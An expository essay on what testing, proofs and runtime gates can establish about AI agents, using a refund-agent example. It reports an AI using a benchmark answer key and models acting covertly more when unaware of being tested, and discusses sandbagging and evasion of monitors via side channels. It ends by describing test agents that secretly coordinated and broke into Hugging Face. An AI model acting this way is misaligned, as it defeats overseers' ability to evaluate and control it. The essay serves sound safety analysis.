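Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will write, so developers rely mainly on tests. A test runs a system on some inputs and checks the outputs, which gives evidence for extensional claims. Tests support a claim about untried inputs more strongly when they are more numerous and more closely resemble real use.

### What a clean record supports

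Suppose the refund agent fails on a fraction *p* of requests, perhaps by refunding the wrong order. A tester picks *n* requests at random from those that customers send and runs the agent on each. If the runs are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

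(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 runs, that is about 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses.

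| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

At one test per second, three billion tests take 95 years. A thousand copies of the system could finish in five weeks, but a person or program must also judge three billion outputs. If the judge detects only half of all failures, each run has only a *p*/2 chance of producing a recorded failure, so the bound doubles to 6/*n*. No number of clean runs can bound the rate of a kind of failure that the judge never detects.

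The runs must also be independent. If an agent handles 3,000 rewordings of one request in the same way, they provide little more evidence than a single test. Many published results also don't report uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on testing language models, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Only 16 per cent of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

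If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.16 per cent. Developers who repair the fault cannot delete that run from the record, because the repaired agent is a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is another long period without failures. This is especially true of language models, because retraining a model to fix one reply can change its replies to unrelated prompts.

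### Failure rates too low to test

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

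Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test such software by running it. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or over 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

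Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with almost no information, the probability that a system will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only an even chance of another thousand. The same starting belief gives a 95 per cent probability that the hourly failure rate is below about 3/*t*₀, which matches the earlier bound.

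Finding and fixing faults improves a system, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system in which the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

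Regulators certify aircraft software, but testing is only part of the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system has no dangerous faults, *n* hours of testing without failure can support a prediction of another 10*n* failure-free hours. A manufacturer might need confidence for only 100,000 hours in the first year, when few aircraft are flying, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. Experience from that year would support the prediction for the next.

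The engineers' initial confidence comes from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Intensional evidence can therefore greatly reduce the number of tests needed to support an extensional claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this understanding infeasible for machine learning, so the tenfold reduction may not apply to an AI system.

A system that is used more often also needs more testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's calculations, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing. If it received one input per day and each test still took a tenth of a second, 1.3 years would be enough. A language model that answers billions of prompts needs far more testing than a rarely used system, because even a very rare failure will happen often.

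In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on the dependability that can be validated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. By 2011, faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation and the method of judging results could be trusted.

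### When use differs from the tests

The calculations so far assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. This assumption matters more than the number of tests, because more tests of the same kind cannot correct for a difference between tests and use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

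We can sometimes allow for a difference between the tests and actual use. If no kind of request is more than *k* times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate under test conditions, so the bound becomes 3*k*/*n*. For example, if international orders make up 1 per cent of the tests but 10 per cent of requests in December, 3,000 clean runs support a bound of 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

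This correction doesn't work for requests that the tests left out entirely. Suppose one customer in a hundred writes in Welsh, but every test was in English. The agent could pass a million of these tests and still fail on every Welsh request, a failure rate of 1 per cent.

An adversary creates a more serious difference between testing and use by searching for inputs that cause failures. A random sample measures how common such inputs are, but an attacker needs to find only one. A prompt that no ordinary customer would write can cause thousands of failures once somebody posts it online and others use it.

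Even an attacker who guesses can succeed by trying often enough. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Running 3,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. Ulurmak and Kurban stress that success rates for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) depend on the attacker's assumed abilities, the number of attempts and how researchers judge success. They recommend that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and report it. If a team of expert attackers finds no failure, this supports a claim only about attackers with similar methods and effort.

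### When a model recognises a test

A model can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use because it responds to signs that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. The term doesn't imply consciousness, since any input feature that differs between tests and ordinary use can affect the output.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that the AI developer Anthropic reported in March 2026. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. The model inferred from the unusually specific questions that it was being tested, worked out which benchmark it was, found the answer key and used it. People would normally read a high score as evidence that the model can do research, but an assessor looking only at the answers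 could not tell whether the model had researched them or taken them from the key.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, including conversations and coding work, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five closed questions about whether it came from a test. They chose the questions separately for each model by trying combinations from a list of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts. A transcript's score was the fraction of answers that classified it as a test.

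Each model's result is an AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random transcript from real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest AUROC among that company's models. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 transcripts and nine models, found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

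These figures depend on the choice of transcripts and questions. Li and colleagues found that every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. In their experiment, the identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, though it should have made no difference. Using the same questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. The method also gives a model the whole transcript and asks it directly about testing. During a real test, a model has only the transcript so far, and may never assess whether it is being tested.

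Other researchers look for signs that a model recognises a test, without asking the model. They count how often it writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, or look for a representation of testing in its internal activity. The table gives results from Anthropic, as reported by Li and colleagues and by Vishwarupe and colleagues.

| Evidence of recognition | Setting | How often |
|---|---|---|
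| The model mentions testing | Claude Sonnet 4.5, from earlier to later in training | 20%, rising to 80% |
| The model mentions testing | Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment evaluation | about 9% |
| Internal activity represents testing | SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark | about 26% |
| Internal activity represents testing | A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal activity represents testing | Real conversations that users had agreed to share | under 1% |

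The rows come from different models and settings, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Counting written mentions probably underestimates how often models recognise tests, because a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them. Training may also increase recognition without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues cite research by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that during training aimed only at improving its capabilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed.

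None of these measurements shows that recognising a test changes what a model does. To show that, researchers have to vary recognition and observe the behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with covert actions, which are actions that a model hides from its users or developers. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model took covert actions more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. OpenAI had trained the model to avoid covert actions. The training reduced them in tests but also made the model more aware of its situation, so some of the apparent improvement may disappear in use.

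### Two policies that pass exactly the same tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises what such behaviour means for evaluators. A *policy* assigns probabilities to a model's possible actions, given the interaction history and a signal *z*. The signal is anything the model can observe that correlates with being tested, such as the wording of a standing instruction.

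An evaluation covers a finite set of possible histories. If two policies behave identically on all of these histories, for every value of *z* that can occur in the evaluation, then by the theorem no test in the evaluation can distinguish them, even if they behave differently elsewhere.

To prove this, write *o*ᵢ for the evaluator's *i*th message, *a*ᵢ for the model's reply, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ for everything before them. If *z* has finitely many values, the probability of a complete history *h* under policy π is

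P(*h*) = Σ P(*z*) × Π P(*o*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ₋₁) π(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ₋₁, *o*ᵢ, *z*),

where the sum is over the values of *z* and the product is over the steps of the history. The evaluator determines the probabilities of the messages, which are the same for both policies. The probabilities of the replies are also the same, by assumption. Every possible record of the evaluation is therefore equally likely under either policy, so any rule for interpreting the record gives each verdict with the same probability for both.

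The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, and it does not show that ordinary training produces two such policies. It does show that repeating the same evaluation cannot solve the problem, because any number of runs would give the same evidence about both policies.

These policies differ extensionally, but the evaluation misses the difference because it does not cover the inputs on which their outputs differ. No test of outputs can reveal a purely intensional difference, so an assessor needs evidence from inside the models to detect one.

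Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge across the lava during evaluation, but appear only half the time in use. One policy avoids lava everywhere, while another follows a safe path when it detects enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 evaluation runs, the first policy failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

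Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its standing instruction indicated a test and another when it indicated real use. The model chose the right label on every new prompt. This proves that such a model can exist, but the training rewarded exactly this behaviour. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds. An evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

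If tests look more like real use, a policy has less scope to treat them differently. Let *I* be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, measured in natural units, with tests and use equally likely. *I* is 0 if the observations reveal nothing and about 0.69 if they always reveal the answer. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between tests and use by at most

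√(2*I*).

*I* must be no more than 0.005 for the difference to be at most 0.1. This is a weak guarantee for rare failures, because a model that never fails in tests could still fail in 10 per cent of uses. Reducing the possible difference to 0.1 per cent requires *I* to be at most 0.0000005, so the tests must be almost impossible to distinguish from use. When recognition is perfect, the formula gives a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing.

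More varied and more hostile tests can reveal new failures, but Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that they may still contain signs that the model is being tested. If developers then train a model to pass the new tests, it may learn to fail only when those signs are absent. Santos-Grueiro also trained models to ignore such signs. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in several experiments, but in some of them the sign was still detectable in the model's internal activity, so the method does not guarantee that the behaviour is gone.

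### Measuring the gap between tests and use

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the difference in behaviour directly, whatever causes it. Let P_T be how often a model shows some behaviour in test-like settings, and P_D how often it does so on the same tasks in settings that resemble use. The *evaluation differential* is

ED = P_T − P_D.

A negative value means the behaviour is more common in use than in tests. So that different behaviours can be compared, ED is divided by the sum of the scores' typical spread and a small constant that prevents division by zero.

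In one worked example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10 per cent of uses. If other evidence puts ED, the test rate minus the rate in use, at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 + 20 = 25 per cent and the claim is false, even though the test results seem to support it. Dividing ED by the spread gives about −0.6, which statisticians usually call a medium-sized effect.

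Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that ED cannot be calculated from an average over both settings. Suppose one model always shows a behaviour in tests and never in use, while another shows it half the time in both. If half of the data comes from each setting, both models average 50 per cent, but ED is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. An ordinary benchmark usually contains only test-like settings, so it measures only P_T and provides even less information about ED.

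To estimate ED, an auditor rebuilds the test tasks to look like ordinary use, runs the same version of the model in both settings and compares the results. Independent raters try to tell the two settings apart, which helps to identify clues the model might use. The auditor then removes these clues one at a time to see which affect the behaviour. This can reveal effects unrelated to recognising a test. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found a 24-point difference in its score for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) depending on whether users phrased their prompts as questions.

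The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the test imitates real use. Models may respond to clues that human raters miss, and some tasks, such as competition problems, exist only as tests. The original statistical problem also remains for rare failures. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 runs of each setting can't detect a change in the failure rate from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied their method only to published reports, none of which contained a matched comparison with real use, so they did not measure ED for any model.

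### What tests can establish

One test can prove that a failure or capability exists. One payment of 150 pounds refutes the claim about the refund agent's limit, and if a model writes one working exploit for a piece of software, that proves it can do so under those conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that such claims hold even when a model behaves differently in tests and in use. But the result may not show how often the behaviour occurs in use. A model might act badly in a test because it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

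The BrowseComp incident showed that Claude Opus 4.6 could find and use an answer key, but not that it could have found the answers through research.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a capability is absent. The model may be underperforming deliberately (*sandbagging*), or the tester may have used the wrong prompt. For example, Li and colleagues found that the same models distinguished tests from real use better when asked questions chosen to suit each model. A capability test therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and a better method may reveal more.

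Tests can also support useful claims about failure rates when failures are tolerable and the conditions of use are stable. Littlewood and Strigini were pessimistic only about extremely low failure rates, and considered accurate predictions possible for much ordinary software with more modest goals. A shop with 50 refund requests a day receives 18,250 a year. Supporting a claim that its agent will make fewer than one mistake a year on average takes about 55,000 test runs without a mistake, which is feasible with automated tests if they resemble real requests. The limit check can prevent large payments, so the tests only have to cover less costly mistakes, such as refunding the wrong item.

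The shop can also check real payments after the agent goes into service. Suppose it checks 1,000 random payments from the past month and finds 20 mistakes. The estimated error rate for that month is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. These payments were ordinary use, so the agent cannot have behaved differently for the check, provided that nothing revealed in advance which payments the shop would examine. This method finds mistakes only after they happen, which is acceptable for a wrong refund of 20 pounds but not for a failure that kills someone.

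## Certifying a single run and the actions it takes

An assessor can settle a claim about one finished run by checking a complete and accurate trace, because the run took finitely many steps and those steps can no longer change. Undecidability is not an obstacle, because the assessor doesn't have to predict anything. But the trace must include the step in question, and the assessor needs a reason to trust it.

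An assessor can often certify something useful without the whole trace. They may be able to check the answer, check which model produced it, or rely on a gate that inspects each action.

### Checking the answer

An assessor can check that a program has sorted a thousand numbers without knowing how it did so, whether by insertion sort, merge sort or a language model's guess. Comparing each number with the next takes 999 comparisons and shows whether the list is in ascending order. To show that the list contains the right numbers, the program can output each number's position in the original list. A checker then confirms that every position appears exactly once and that each number matches the one at that position in the original.

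The list of positions is a *witness*, extra output that makes an answer easy to check. A program that supplies a witness with every answer is a *certifying algorithm*. *GraphTrials* (2024) gives a formal definition based on work by McConnell and colleagues. For a program that should compute a function *f*, a checker receives an input *x*, an answer *y* and a witness *w*, and accepts only if *f*(*x*) = *y*. There must also be a simple proof that the checker accepts only correct answers.

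For example, suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, with the numbers 7 and −3 as a witness. The checker confirms that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, and that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side of this equation, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. The checker needs only a few multiplications and divisions, and doesn't have to search for a divisor.

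*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes how the developers of LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, adopted this approach in about 1995 and rewrote all their algorithms to supply witnesses. A wrong answer then goes unnoticed only if the checker also accepts an invalid witness. The checker itself can be proved correct. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues used one tool to verify the checkers' code and another to prove the mathematics behind the witnesses. They considered the algorithms themselves too complex for the automatic tools of the time.

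Witnesses can be hard to produce or to check, and there can be a trade-off between the two. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) reports that early programs for solving the satisfiability problem gave proofs that were very easy to check but hard to produce, while modern ones mostly give proofs that are easy to produce but harder to check.

A proof in Lean is likewise a witness for the theorem it proves. But many answers have no such witness. No short calculation can confirm that a customer's parcel arrived broken or that a reply was tactful.

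### Checking where an answer came from

A customer who pays for answers from one model may receive them from a cheaper one. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that a provider may use different weights, lower precision or fewer operations than the customer requested, and that the answer alone does not reveal this. An assessor may therefore want to certify that particular weights produced a particular output from a particular input.

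The simplest check is *replay*, in which an assessor who has the weights runs the model again with the same input and seed. Replay isn't conclusive about what the model outputs, because computers don't always do the same arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that graphics processors (GPUs) differ in how they round and in the order of their additions, so the same model, input and seed can give different outputs on different GPUs. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the order can also depend on how many requests a provider's server processes together. A tiny difference can change one token, which can then change all the later ones.

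Some engineers remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that fixes the order of operations so that honest runs on the same type of hardware produce bit-identical outputs, and anyone can settle a dispute by checking whether two outputs are equal. *LLM-42* (2026) removes the variation only where needed, such as in audits, by generating tokens with the usual fast method, checking them, and going back if the check finds a mismatch.

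Other methods tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would choose with the same seed. The seed leaves little freedom in the choice of tokens, so any departure from the agreed model soon becomes noticeable. The test requires no extra work from the provider. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished correct outputs from those of a model with weights rounded to four bits, with an AUROC above 0.999. A version that compares the network's internal values needed only two tokens.

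An agent's run also includes ordinary code, which an assessor can replay exactly if everything that varied was recorded. *Causal Agent Replay* treats each reply from the model as a recorded input and separately measures how often the model chooses the same action again. For the refund agent, an assessor could feed the recorded payment order back into the limit check to see whether the check approves it, even if the model never writes the same order again.

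In *hardware attestation*, a processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key stored inside the processor. The software can also attach its own signature to each output. The assessor compares the hash with that of the approved software. This needs far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the assessor must trust the manufacturer and the security of the key. In 2018, researchers published an attack called Foreshadow that extracted such keys from Intel processors.

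A *cryptographic proof of inference* relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. Lim and Yong split a model's calculation into chunks. The provider first publishes *commitments*, short strings that prevent it from later changing the values that pass between chunks. A random draw then selects some chunks, and the provider proves that the arithmetic in them is correct. It must always prove the first and last chunks, which connect the calculation to the prompt and the answer.

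For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the calculation had 163 chunks. Proving five of them took 1,259 seconds (about 21 minutes) on a machine with two terabytes of memory. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. Two of the five were the first and last chunks, and the other three were drawn at random. If exactly one of the other 161 chunks is false, the chance of finding it is 3/161, or less than 2 per cent. It would take 37 independent audits to have an even chance of detecting this kind of cheating, and 160 to have a 95 per cent chance.

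The random draw must also come from outside, after the provider has fixed its commitments. If the commitments alone determine the draw, a cheating provider can invent values, see which chunks it would have to prove, and try again until the draw misses the false ones. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a much smaller model.

Proofs are also taking less time per request. Most of the computation comes from the model's weights rather than the text, so several requests can share a proof. Lim and Yong proved 12 requests together for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in 182 seconds, 6.5 times faster than with separate proofs. This is still far slower than generating the replies.

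These proofs concern a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. For TinyLlama, this version and the ordinary one ranked the same token first at only about 85 per cent of positions in a test text. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider instead commits to the scores behind each choice of token and proves how far they differ from the full-precision model's scores. The proof allows for rounding but can still reveal that the provider substituted a different model.

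| Method | What a successful check supports | What the assessor relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The model gives this output, or one very close to it, for this input and seed | A trusted copy of the model | Running the model again |
| Hardware attestation | Approved software on this machine produced this output | The manufacturer and the security of the key | Special hardware |
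| Cryptographic proof | A whole-number version of the model gives this output, as far as the proved chunks show | The cryptography and the translation of the model into equations | About 21 minutes for 5 of 163 chunks of a 70-billion-parameter model |

Replay and cryptographic proofs establish the extensional claim that a model would produce a given output, but not that the provider ran the model at the time. A provider that returned a stored reply to the same prompt and seed would pass a replay. Lim and Yong note that their own proofs are not evidence that an earlier ordinary run took place. Attestation can support the intensional claim that the approved software ran, if the hardware is trustworthy. Most customers need only the extensional claim, since a stored reply is as good as a new one if the model would have written the same words.

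None of these methods shows that an output was correct or harmless. A provider could prove that the agreed model ordered a payment of 150 pounds, but the proof would not reverse the payment.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Preventing a bad action requires inspecting it before it takes effect. In computer science, a *monitor* is a program that watches another program's actions and can stop that program. The refund agent's gate is a monitor for payments, except that it refuses a payment without stopping the agent.

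Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules that a program breaks at a definite point in its run, after which nothing can undo the violation. The limit arises because a monitor has observed only the actions so far. It can enforce "never pay more than 100 pounds" by stopping the program just before the payment that would break the limit. It cannot enforce "every request eventually gets an answer" because the program has not definitely broken this rule at any point in its run. It also cannot enforce the confidentiality rule, because that rule compares what a program publishes for two different secrets and a monitor observes only one run.

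Amer and colleagues note that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress or insert actions. For instance, if the shop must answer every request within 24 hours, the monitor could send a standard reply just before the deadline.

### When a perfect filter or monitor exists

Amer and colleagues proved two theorems about when such checks can be perfect. The first concerns a *guard*, a program that reads a prompt and a model's output and always decides whether to block the output. A guard is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce every finite text, given a suitable prompt and seed, then an exact guard exists if and only if it is decidable whether a text is forbidden.

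If a procedure decides whether a text is forbidden, a guard can run it. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists and we want to know whether some text is forbidden. We can try prompts and seeds in turn until the model produces the text, which must happen eventually, and then give that prompt and text to the guard. The guard's verdict is always correct, so this procedure decides the question.

If the question of which texts are forbidden is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, we could correct those errors with a table, and the corrected guard would decide the question. For the same reason, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

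A guard can enforce a list of banned phrases without error, but no guard can do the same for a rule against false statements of arithmetic or a rule against programs that would perform a harmful action when run. For either of these rules, even a guard that makes random choices would be wrong at least half the time on some text.

The theorem does not apply directly to a model with a maximum reply length, since that model can produce only finitely many texts. An exact guard exists for such a model, although nobody may know how to build it. The theorem also does not show that errors are common. Nearly all outputs in ordinary use belong to some finite set, and a guard that passes only the permitted texts in that set would rarely block anything it should pass, but someone would first have to find out which texts in the set are permitted.

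Attackers can make rare errors expensive. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least the product of the probability that the user is an attacker, the probability that the attack succeeds, and the smallest loss from a successful attack. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds and each successful attack costs at least 100,000 pounds, the expected loss is at least one pound per use, however well the guard performs for everyone else.

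Their second theorem concerns exact monitors, which stop a program just before its first violation and never otherwise. For any safety property, an exact monitor exists if and only if it is decidable whether a finite sequence of actions violates the property. The proof is similar. Given an exact monitor, we can test a sequence by feeding it to the monitor one action at a time and checking whether the monitor stops it.

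This condition is often easy to meet. To find out whether a sequence of payments exceeds 100 pounds in total, we only have to add them up. A monitor can therefore stop a payment of 150 pounds even when no general procedure could have predicted it from the program's code.

Monitoring is harder when the harm lies in the content of an action. Suppose the agent can email a program to a customer, and the rule forbids sending programs that would delete the customer's files. Before the email is sent, the monitor must determine whether the program would delete them, which is the same undecidable problem as a guard's. A second monitor on the customer's computer could prevent the harm by blocking any attempt to delete the files.

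### From a small gate to a claim about every input

The shop can make an all-inputs claim about its refund agent without knowing how the language model works. Suppose a separate program, the gate, holds the only credentials for the shop's payment account. It records the total paid on each request and handles orders one at a time. The gate refuses any order from the agent that would bring the total for that request above 100 pounds.

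The argument has two premises:

1. Every payment passes through the gate.
2. The gate never approves a payment that would take the total for a request above 100 pounds.

It follows that the agent never pays more than 100 pounds on any request. This holds for every customer message, seed and set of weights, even if the shop replaces the model or an attacker controls everything the model writes. The second premise is about a few lines of code, and an assessor can prove it with a loop invariant, as with the earlier refund program. Handling one order at a time matters because the code could otherwise read a recorded total of zero for two simultaneous orders of 60 pounds and approve both.

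The conclusion is extensional, but the first premise is intensional, because it concerns the route that payments take. An assessor can support that premise by finding out who holds the credentials and which programs can reach the bank.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of design, in which safety depends on a simple, thoroughly checked guard and on few or no assumptions about the AI component. They also point out its main difficulty. A guard can read the amount from a payment order, but a guard for a self-driving car has to locate the other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. The guard then has the same weaknesses as the system it is supposed to control.

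*Intent-Driven Computing* builds the first premise into a programming language. Programs in this language can only produce an *intent*, a finite description of a proposed action. The only rule for carrying out an intent requires the gate's approval and adds an entry to a ledger, so every action is approved beforehand and recorded. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, which reveals changes to a single entry. Someone who controls the whole ledger could still rewrite an entry and recompute all the later hashes, so an outsider should keep a copy of the latest hash.

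A proof about a gate's design may not apply to the gate in use. McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, reports computer-checked proofs that every action in such a system passes the gate. He also wrote a formal specification of the running software and compared the two on random inputs. The 188th input revealed a fault that ordinary tests had missed in the code that handles permissions. After he fixed it, more than 70,000 random sequences produced no disagreement. This is good evidence, but it has the same limits as other testing.

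### How the argument can fail

The argument fails if an action can bypass the gate. McCann gives the example of an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that checks only the emails. The agent could look up private data and send it out past the filter by putting it in the address of a web page it requests. He also calculates that a monitor that misses 1 per cent of actions at random has a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one of 100 actions. A missed action may be harmless, so this is not the probability of a violation. But an agent that looks for a gap may find one much sooner than it would by chance.

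Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. A gate that limits each request to 100 pounds does not prevent 50 payments of 100 pounds on 50 false requests. The shop could add a daily limit, which the gate can also enforce exactly. Such rules work only for combinations that someone has thought of and can describe in terms of actions the gate observes.

Finally, the rule may be wrong. If the gate compares numbers but ignores currencies, it will approve a refund of 100 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth far more than 100 pounds. It may also approve a payment to the wrong person. McCann acknowledges that a system of this kind faithfully enforces a bad policy. A strict rule can also block legitimate refunds, such as one to a customer who is owed 120 pounds.

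### Whether Rice's theorem limits monitors

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann argues that Rice's theorem also limits runtime monitors, so that none can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy unless it restricts which programs it monitors. McCann works for Mashin, whose software uses the kind of gate he recommends, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that other approaches fail.

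A monitor cannot always judge correctly if it must give its verdict before the program has chosen an action, because it would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do. But a monitor can wait until the program requests an action and then judge the request. Amer and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a monitor can do this without error for any program, whenever the rule is decidable for finite sequences of actions.

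A monitor takes a list of the actions a program has taken so far, and programs that later behave very differently can produce the same list. Rice's theorem doesn't cover monitors because it concerns procedures that take a program and return a verdict on the function it computes. McCann defines the systems he criticises as procedures of this kind, which map programs to "allow" or "deny".

McCann's recommendation depends on the same distinction. He explains that Rice's theorem does not apply to a gate that checks declared actions, and says that a monitor able to block actions is "no longer a monitor" but a governance boundary. Much of the disagreement is therefore about words, since Schneider, like Amer and colleagues, uses "monitor" for a program that can stop another. McCann is right that a system that only observes cannot prevent anything, and that it may miss actions it was never connected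 to. These limits on what a monitor can observe and stop do not depend on Rice's theorem.

He also claims that developers cannot add such a gate to an existing system. That may be true of his strict version, in which the programming language has no other way to act. But for a single kind of action, moving the credentials to a separate service is often enough, and the shop could do this without rewriting its agent.

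### What the records of the Hugging Face attack establish

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that required them to exploit software flaws, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. But they all installed software through the same internal service, Artifactory, which did not separate its users. Agents could leave messages for each other by creating directories in its cache. This required only the permissions for installing software, so a check on individual permissions would not have prevented it.

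*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what happened. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

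The investigators' strongest findings are about which agent sent which message, because they could compare the board with the agents' transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board. They could also identify the agent that posted working Hugging Face credentials and later found a way to make the company's server share unrelated data.

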